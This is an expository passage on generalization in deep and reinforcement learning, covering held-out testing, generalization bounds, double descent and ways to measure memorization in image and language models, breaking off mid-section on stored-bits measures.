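# Generalization in deep learning and reinforcement learning: how it is defined, benchmarked and told apart from memorization

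## Training, testing and the difference between them

In machine learning, generalization is success on cases that a system did not encounter during training. For example, two programs might both learn to finish the first level of a platform game every time. One has learned to jump when a pit appears, while the other has learned a fixed sequence of button presses, such as right for forty frames, jump, right for twelve, jump again. Their scores on that level are identical, but if one pit is moved a little to the left, the first program still finishes and the second falls in.

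Real agents can rely on memorization more than their scores suggest. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes an agent trained on 10 million frames of Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. Eating the pellet would have earned points, but the agent ignored it and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had a strong habit of shooting from the far left. When the researchers inverted the triangle of enemy ships, it kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. These tests show that the failure happens, but they can't show how often, because they used only a few hand-made screens, chosen after visualizations had already hinted at memorization.

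Finding out how often takes a measurement, and the standard one comes from supervised learning.

### Examples, loss and held-out data

In supervised learning, every example pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a photo with the label "cat" or a patient's record with whether the patient survived. The model, usually a neural network, produces a guess from the input. A loss function compares the guess with the correct answer and gives a number that is larger for worse guesses. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce the average loss on a collection of examples called the training set.

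A low training loss is, by itself, little evidence that a model generalizes. A lookup table that stores every training photo with its label has a training loss of zero but can't classify a new photo. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this kind of problem overfitting, meaning a closer fit to the training data than to the distribution the data came from.

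To estimate how well a model will do on new cases, developers keep some examples out of training, called the held-out set or test set, and measure the loss on those. Many projects also hold out a third portion, the validation set, for choosing settings during development. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why testing on held-out examples works. If the model is already fixed when it is tested on a fresh sample of n cases, its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on all cases from that source, and the likely error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the estimate from 1,000 test cases within about 0.043 of the expected loss, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to about 0.014. The same calculation is not valid on the training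 set, because the model was fitted to those cases.

The generalization gap is the expected test loss minus the expected training loss. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a model φ and a loss function L as

$$\text{GenGap}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}[L(\phi,x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}[L(\phi,x,y)]$$

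Here x is an input, y its correct answer, and 𝔼 the average over examples from the data set named underneath. Some invented numbers for four programs that sort photos into cats and dogs, with error rate as the loss:

| Program | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, guesses on unknown photos | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large network | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Small network | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
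| Coin flip on every photo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The lookup table only memorizes and, as expected, has the largest gap. But the coin flip has the smallest gap and is useless, and the small network has a smaller gap than the large one but makes more mistakes on new photos. Kirk and colleagues point out the coin-flip problem and recommend using the gap alongside test performance. They also warn that test cases from a different source than the training cases may simply be easier or harder, in which case a gap of zero need not mean perfect generalization.

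### The same source or a different one

A model can be tested in-distribution or out-of-distribution. In-distribution testing draws the test cases from the same source as the training cases. The usual formal assumption is that all the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), as if someone had shuffled one pile and dealt it into two. Out-of-distribution testing draws the test cases from a different source, such as another hospital, camera or year.

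*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) separates two kinds of error. Out-of-sample error arises because the model learned from a limited number of examples from a source. Out-of-distribution error is the difference in error when the model is tested on another source. More examples from the original source should reduce out-of-sample error, but they are not guaranteed to reduce out-of-distribution error.

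Hospitals give good examples of such shifts, since each has its own patients and equipment. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for studying these shifts, includes the task of spotting tumours in images of tissue. A model was consistently accurate on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and somewhat less so on images from one held-out hospital. On a different held-out hospital, its accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten training runs that differed only in random seed. When the researchers added some of that hospital's images to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose significantly, which suggests that the cause was the change of hospital and not that its images were harder.

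The drop is often smaller. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the accuracy of CatBoost, a decision-tree method, fell from 0.934 in-distribution to 0.892 out-of-distribution on one intensive-care task, and from 0.71 to 0.674 in predicting length of stay. Performance can even improve. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) compares models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Training on data from hospital 199 instead of the test hospital's own data raised the AUC by 0.06 for patients of hospital 73 but lowered it by 0.04 for patients of hospital 338. Losses were more common than gains, but the term "out-of-distribution" describes only where the test cases came from, not how hard they are.

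### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from occasional numerical rewards rather than from correct answers. Its actions change the state of its environment. In a video game, the state is the full situation at one moment, including the positions of the player, the enemies and the coins. The action is a button press, and the reward is the number of points that result from it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. An episode is one run from start to finish, ending in death, victory or a time limit. The return is the total reward in an episode, so an agent that collects rewards of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 10 before the level ends has a return of 11. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, mostly by trial and error.

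The standard mathematical form for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts,

$$M = (S, A, R, T, p)$$

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing there. Last comes p(s₀), the probability of starting in state s₀. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy π* has the highest expected return:

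$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The average is over starting states, the policy's choices and any randomness in the environment. When episodes have no fixed end, the sum can grow without limit, so researchers commonly multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.999, a coin worth one point counts for 0.95 if it is 50 steps away and 0.61 if it is 500 steps away. Often the agent observes only a screen or a camera image rather than the whole state, so it may need to remember earlier observations.

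Nothing in these five parts mentions a test set. An MDP describes one environment, and the objective is to do well in that environment. (Treating a whole collection of levels as one object takes an extension, the contextual Markov decision process, or CMDP.)

### Why one field kept a test set and the other did not

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) write in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that supervised data sets always come with separate training and test sets, while reinforcement learning researchers customarily used the same environments for training and testing.

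Modern supervised learning always separates training data from test data, but this practice took decades to form. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* quotes a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, which says that early researchers in pattern recognition often designed and tested a classifier on the same data. A dispute led to what may be the first split. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and used it to collect 1,800 handwritten characters, 36 from each of 50 writers. They then reported that they could not reproduce the results of a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe asked them for the data, trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. The error rate was about 60%, which he blamed on too little data, suggesting that a thousand alphabets might be needed. Chao Kong Chow later reduced the error to 41.7% on the same split.

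Bledsoe divided the data by writer, which makes for a harder test than shuffling the characters, because a shuffle could have put the same person's handwriting in both the training and test sets. The question of what should be new about a test case was therefore there from the start, even if few people remembered this data set by the time splitting data this way became common practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* dates that change to the late 1980s, with shared collections such as the UCI repository of 1987 and the speech data set TIMIT, which had a fixed training and test split.

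*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explains why reinforcement learning did without a held-out test set. An agent's actions affect the data it gets, so it can't be tested on a fixed data set. Evaluators instead use a simulator, which can generate unlimited fresh data, so there seemed to be no need to hold any back.

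They accepted that argument for overfitting to particular data, but they worried about overfitting to the environment, in which an algorithm is so customized to one benchmark that it does poorly on others it was intended for. A designer with a simulator can try out settings without limit and learns more about the coming test each time. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a small benchmark in which a weak car has to get up a hill. The best policy is well known, so a program that stores it without learning anything will beat every program that does learn. They proposed testing agents on many environments drawn from a distribution, for example a simulated helicopter that meets a different, unknown wind in each trial.

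The fresh-data argument is weaker for deep networks, because fresh episodes don't always contain fresh levels. A game that always opens on the same level can supply a million episodes of that level, and a large network can store a lot of information about it. Cobbe and colleagues describe agents that master ten levels of a game and then often fail catastrophically on the eleventh. In such cases the learned policy itself has overfitted, not only the algorithm behind it.

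According to Kirk and colleagues, classical reinforcement learning used "generalization" to mean handling new states of the same MDP. Agents need this ability because a game can have far more possible screens than any agent will ever visit, so in most situations the agent has to act on what it learned in similar ones. But an agent can do this well and still fail on the next level. The main benchmarks, Atari console games and the simulated bodies of the MuJoCo physics engine, didn't test for this because they scored each policy on the same environment it had trained in. Kirk and colleagues cite several studies in which such policies did badly after even slight changes to the environment.

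The lack of a separate test set also affected which methods researchers used. In supervised learning, they reduce overfitting with regularization techniques, such as penalizing large parameters or switching off random parts of the network during training. Cobbe and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning used these techniques less often, presumably because they offer no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. In their own experiments, which used separate levels for testing, both techniques narrowed the gap between training and test performance.

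In 2018, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* still treated it as an open question whether memorization and overfitting have counterparts in reinforcement learning. A year later, *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* called the formal meaning of "generalize" in the field "somewhat unclear". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents can overfit to map layouts, traffic patterns and even simulator bugs, and advises using different distributions for training, validation and testing. For a network controller, that means holding out link failures and high-load days as well as random seeds. This is stricter than splitting one shuffled dataset, as in supervised learning, because it makes out-of-distribution testing routine.

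### Skill or memory

A high score can come from a skill that transfers or from a remembered answer, and whether the difference matters depends partly on what the system is for. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which is customizing an algorithm to the conditions it is meant for, from overfitting, which is customizing it to the evaluation at the expense of performance in those conditions. A stored sequence of button presses is a perfectly good solution if the only goal is to finish level one of a game, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the score as evidence of how the system would do on level two.

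Testing generalization depends on the test cases being new, and for a long time testers could make sure they were. Bledsoe knew which 40 writers were in the training set. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, testers neither know nor control what models trained on huge web crawls have already seen, and the training data may include the test questions. This is known as contamination.

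## Predicting how well a neural network generalizes without a test set

A held-out test set uses up data that could have gone into training, and its score does not show why a model generalizes well or badly. Researchers in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, have long tried to calculate a generalization bound from the training run alone. This bound is an upper limit on the generalization gap that holds with a stated probability. The classical bounds are far too loose to be useful for modern neural networks. Since 2016, researchers have disagreed about whether the theory needs replacing or people were using the wrong part of it.

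### Counting the possible models

The Hoeffding margins for test sets don't apply to the training set, because training searches a large class of models for one that fits the sample, and some models will fit by luck. The classical solution, called uniform convergence, is a guarantee that covers every model in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks.

For a class H with a finite number of models |H|, the derivation in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) combines two facts. For a single model and n training examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a gap larger than ε at no more than e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one model in the class has a gap that large is then at most |H| times as big. Setting this product equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

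$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

So the bound shrinks with more examples and grows with the number of models. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. If the network is trained on 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion images, or a network with only 45 parameters.

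Counting settings is a crude measure because many settings compute nearly the same function. A more refined measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. It can be very different from the parameter count. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α and an infinite VC dimension. But the VC dimension doesn't help much for large neural networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, worst-case VC bounds for networks grow at least as fast as the number of parameters and are often vacuous too.

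The classical explanation could still hold if training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the network's function class, because the network's effective capacity would then be much lower than its size suggests.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so a network can only get these labels right by memorizing them.

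The networks stored nearly all of them. These are the results without regularization; with the true labels, all three networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
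| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could even fit images of pure random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were evidently learning the remaining pattern while memorizing the random labels.

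The experiment shows that a bound can't explain the network's generalization if it depends only on the network's design, the training procedure and the number of images. These are the same for true and random labels, so the bound is too. With random labels, the Inception network's gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large and can't explain why the gap is only 14 points with the true labels. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much a single training example can affect the result, because it ignores the labels.

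Regularization doesn't explain the difference either. Randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights raised Inception's CIFAR-10 test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, but removing all of it still left accuracy at 59.80%, down from 77.84% and far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Even with two regularizers, the ImageNet network learned 91% of the random labels.

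The classical theorems still hold. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a small class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. A network without this guarantee may still generalize well on a particular source. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the trained weights, since those differ between the two runs. It shows only that a network could memorize its training images when the labels are real, not that it does.

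### Double descent

All the networks in the table have more parameters than training images, which statisticians traditionally advised against. In the traditional picture, test error follows a U-shape as a model grows: it falls while the model is too simple for the pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues continued the curve to much larger models and found that test error fell a second time. This is double descent, and it happens roughly as follows:

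1. A small model can't capture the pattern in the data, so adding parameters helps at first.
2. Near the size at which the model can just barely fit every training example, test error rises. Very few parameter settings fit all the examples, and those settings have to bend to accommodate the noise.
3. Beyond that size, many settings fit perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the model ends up with. In linear models, gradient descent starting from zero finds the setting with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.
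4. Each added parameter widens the choice, so a perfect fit with an even smaller norm may become available. Test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

Two models can fit the training data perfectly and still make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. The weights (1, 1) and (101, −99) both fit this example perfectly. For the similar input (1, 0.9), the first pair predicts 1.9 and the second predicts 11.9. Gradient descent finds the first pair if both weights start at zero.

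Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent to at least 1989 and reproduces it with both a linear model and a modern image network. Some of the other examples are disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second descent disappears if one counts effective rather than nominal parameters. Either way, the raw parameter count is a bad predictor of generalization for large networks. Among networks large enough to reach zero training error, the larger one often generalizes better.

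### Bounds that grow with more data

The size of a network's weights may be an unreliable predictor of its generalization gap, even if training tends to produce small weights. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method, which is similar to a linear model, to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

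Theorists have derived many generalization bounds from quantities such as how far the weights move from their starting values during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how these bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example. Each doubling of the training set reduced test error by about a quarter but increased the bounds by at least 60%, because the weights moved further when there was more data. The bounds scaled better with the amount of data when each update used a larger batch of examples.

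Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved that uniform convergence itself can be unable to explain generalization. In their simplest example, each input has a few informative coordinates and many coordinates of random noise. A linear classifier learns the informative part correctly, but its weights also contain the sum of the noise from the training examples. This sum barely affects predictions on new inputs, because it is almost unrelated to their noise. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training example while keeping the labels gives a data set that is exactly as likely as the original, since the noise is symmetric, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong.

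A uniform convergence bound must hold for every model in the class on nearly every data set that could plausibly occur, so it cannot exclude each classifier's own flipped data set. The bound is therefore close to 1 even though the classifier's test error is close to 0. This is true even when the class contains only the models that training actually produces, the most generous version of the effective-capacity idea.

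Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions. They conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points. Their proof concerns constructed problems and two-sided bounds (ones that limit the gap in both directions), and they note that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularization. Work on narrower classes has continued. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews methods that get non-vacuous guarantees by covering only the region of parameter space reached during training, which depends on the data.

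### Testing the measures on thousands of networks

A bound that is too large might still rank networks correctly, which would be enough for choosing between them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They used every combination of three values for seven training and design settings, including depth, width and learning rate, to train 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained the networks to nearly the same low training loss, so that the loss couldn't be used to predict the generalization gap, and then compared 40 complexity measures with the actual gaps.

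They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair backwards and 0 if it is uninformative. A measure could get a high τ just by correlating with one setting, such as depth, so they also calculated a stricter version, Ψ, which compares networks that differ in only one setting and then averages over the seven settings.

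| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from the spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. Networks with a higher bound usually had a smaller gap, the opposite of what the bound predicts. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%, did best. Its τ of 0.484 means that it put about 74% of pairs in the right order, which is informative but not nearly accurate enough to replace testing.

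Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should hold across all the conditions it is meant for, so they scored each measure by its worst case instead of its average. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For every measure, there was some change of settings under which it was wrong every time about whether generalization would improve or worsen.

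This standard is harsh, and the results are more encouraging when broken down by setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, and the norm-based ones did best on changes of learning rate. The effects of changing width and depth were hard to predict with any measure, although some measures based on PAC-Bayes theory, described below, worked across a large share of the conditions.

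No measure that uses only the training set and the trained network can be accurate for every source of data. Two sources can give the same labels to the training images but different labels to most other images. A network that fits the training set could then be nearly perfect on one source and terrible on the other. The measure has the same value in both cases, so it can't be accurate in both. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar and colleagues prove more generally that, for models with enough parameters, no generalization bound of this kind is tight for all learning algorithms and all sources of data. A useful bound therefore has to make assumptions about real data.

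### The reply from compression

Wilson argues that decades-old theory already includes a good bet. The finite-class bound treats all models alike. Instead, one can spread a total weight of 1 over the models before seeing any data, giving each model h a share P(h). For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound then becomes

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With equal shares, P(h) = 1/|H| and the bound reduces to the old formula, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. But if models with a short description get larger shares, the bound depends roughly on how small a file the trained network fits into, rather than on the size of the class. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a range of acceptable weight settings, so the weights don't have to be described more precisely than the network needs. Flat, low-sharpness solutions may generalize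 well because they tolerate rounding and so compress better.

If the 4-megabyte, million-parameter network could be compressed to one kilobyte while keeping its training accuracy, the bound would fall from 15 to about 0.24. A network that fits random labels can't be compressed that far, because storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 21 kilobytes even with the best compression. A file of that size gives a bound of about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure can therefore distinguish a network trained on the true labels from one trained on random labels.

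The error guarantees achieved in practice are surprisingly good. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues from 2022 that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Wilson also shows that a polynomial of degree 150 can, like a neural network, fit noise and still generalize well if training penalizes the higher powers more heavily. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which enormous neural networks are simple, and Wilson proposes compressed size as that measure.

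Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds can be non-vacuous but question how much they explain. The bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the data having the right kind of structure. What counts as simple also depends on the description language, since a model with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. This objection matters a lot for explaining why networks generalize but less for measurement, because the guarantee is valid for any language chosen in advance, whatever the reason the network compresses. Wilson also concedes that it is still an open question why larger networks seem to compress better.

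### Bounds for language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their loss is usually measured in nats per token, where lower is better and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The tokens they train on aren't independent, because each depends on the ones before it. Treating whole documents as the training examples avoids that problem, but the models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a non-vacuous bound requires compressing the model so much that it performs very poorly.

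Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work with individual tokens instead. The central quantity in their bound is the model's compressed size divided by the number of training tokens, C. In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. The bound on the gap, in nats per token, then has four parts:

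- 1.22 for the complexity of the model, which is C times the loss from random guessing
- 0.03 for how much the loss varies between tokens
- 0.47 for adjusting the predictions so that no single token can cost too much
- 0.10 for the accuracy lost in compression

The total is about 1.8. Adding it to a training loss of around 2 guarantees an expected loss below 4, which is far better than guessing but almost double the training loss. The actual gap between training loss and expected loss in such models is usually tiny.

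Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models and found that it improves with model size. The improvement comes from the smaller terms, while the two largest stay constant as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters does. They also used the fall in loss during training to estimate how much information the models had absorbed. This amount grew only as roughly the square root of model size, which would make the complexity term shrink as well, but the resulting bounds are looser at Pythia's sizes.

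The guarantee covers only a compressed and adjusted version of the model, and it concerns different next tokens after the same training contexts. It doesn't cover new documents or the quality of the model's answers. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, still describe the theoretical understanding of language models as "disproportionately nascent" compared with their practical success.

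### Why held-out cases are still needed

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) reports a guaranteed error of at most 8.78% on MNIST for a network with 4.2 million parameters. This is a large improvement on an older type of PAC-Bayes bound, which gives 946.8% for the same network. But a held-out test set still gives a tighter guarantee. The network's error on 10,000 held-out digits was 0.82%, and adding the Hoeffding margin of about 1.4 percentage points for a test of that size gives a bound of roughly 2.2%. That is about a quarter of the new bound and much easier to calculate.

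The large comparisons of complexity measures also relied on held-out images, because there was no other way to find the true generalization gaps. Dziugaite and colleagues still argue for theory because a test score, though precise, applies only to one set of trained weights and one source of data, and doesn't predict how a wider network or a different learning rate would perform. A bound can also be useful when data are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

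None of these methods, though, replaces a held-out test for measuring a finished system. The standard bounds also assume that future cases come from the same source as the training cases, so even a tight bound would not have predicted the tumour detector's erratic results at a new hospital.

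## How memorization is defined and measured

The random-label experiment showed that a network can memorize 50,000 images, but it didn't show which images a network memorizes when the labels are true. A held-out test doesn't show this either, because it gives a single generalization gap for the whole training set. Researchers need a test of whether the model's success on a particular training example depends on having trained on it. They have proposed several such tests, mostly for image labels and text rather than for the sequences of moves that a game-playing agent can memorize. These tests require different amounts of access to the model and its data, and they often give different results for the same example.

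### Leaving one example out

The most direct test is to train with the example, train again without it, and compare. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a formal definition. For a training algorithm A, a data set S and its i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorization score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

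Here h is a trained model and S^∖i is the data set without example i. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights, so in practice each one is the share of many training runs in which the model predicts the example correctly.

Suppose 95% of networks trained with a strange photo of a bee label it correctly, but only 10% of networks trained without it do. The photo's memorization score is the difference, 0.85, so the networks have mostly memorized the label. For an ordinary photo of a bee, the figures might be 98% and 97%. That score is 0.01, because networks can learn to label the photo from the other bee photos. Training accuracy can't separate these two cases, since networks trained with the photos usually label both correctly.

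Feldman also shows that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, so the definition divides the gap among individual examples. If training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 76%, the average score is about 0.24.

Computing the scores directly from this definition is impractical. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that it would take millions of training runs to estimate every score to within about 0.1 for a data set of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was therefore missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so they could use the same networks to estimate the scores for all the examples. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

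About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring examples were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the network's last layer, which was 720 times faster. This found only 38 CIFAR-100 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, so most of the memorization was evidently in the earlier layers.

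The score can miss memorization when the training set contains near-copies. If two photos are almost identical, removing one leaves the other, so both can score near zero even if the network has memorized the picture.

### Reciting text

For language models, the usual test is whether they can recite their training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if two things hold. The training data contains s directly after some k-token prompt p, and the model outputs exactly s when given p and made to choose the likeliest token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. The test takes only one query per string and no retraining, but the tester needs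 the training data. (Partial-prompt tests for leaked benchmark questions work in a similar way.)

Carlini and colleagues ran this test on the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. They counted a string as extractable only if the model reproduced 50 tokens exactly. The extractable share of strings was 19 percentage points higher for models ten times larger, and text that occurred more often in the Pile was easier to extract. For the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, the share rose from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these percentages don't apply to the Pile as a whole, for which Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of at least 1%.

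Later papers often call this "discoverable" memorization and use "extractable" for text that someone can get a model to output without knowing the original prompt, as *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

A test based on one query can miss text that the model would produce if queried repeatedly. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of producing the training text and a higher chance of producing some other continuation. The test misses the text, but a user who samples 100 answers has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability of extracting the text within a given number of queries.

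The opposite error, counting a string as memorized when the model could complete it without having seen it, matters more for telling memorization from generalization. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, a family of models trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the strings correctly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. So predictability explains only a small part of the GPT-Neo result, at least on a sample with so much repeated text.

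A stricter check is to delete the text from the training data and train again. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers picked 1,000 passages that a model could reproduce verbatim and removed every exact copy from the training data of a new model. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of text that models still completed after such filtering, including the alphabet, a run of calendar dates and a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. The dates follow a rule, but a model must have learned the list of presidents from other pages, so completing it is still memorization, though not of the deleted text.

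### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the leave-one-out score to text. For a document x,

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

M is the share of tokens in document x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The first average is over models trained on random subsets S of the data that include x, and the second is over models trained on subsets that leave it out. For each of three text collections, the study trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents.

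A page written in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a school suspension scored 0.28. An automatically generated report on stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection had other reports with nearly the same wording. Among about 38,000 documents with near-copies, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39), whereas in extraction tests, measured memorization rises with repetition.

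The disagreement comes from what each test measures. A poem copied onto a thousand websites has a counterfactual score near zero, since removing one copy barely changes the model's predictions, but the model may well recite it. The low score is misleading both for a copyright owner, who cares about the recitation, and for someone measuring generalization, unless the experimenter removes all the copies together. Some difficult text also gets a low score because even the models trained on it can't predict it.

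The amounts of memorization that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured may not carry over to large commercial models. They trained for 60 passes over the data, although overfitting began at around the fifth, and large models are usually trained for far fewer passes. Training hundreds of copies of a large model to check would be too expensive.

### Memorization as stored bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure how much information a model holds about a text. Their method relies on a link between prediction and compression: a model that assigns a text probability p can be used to compress it to about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model, θ̂, with a reference model, θ, that stands for general knowledge of the language:

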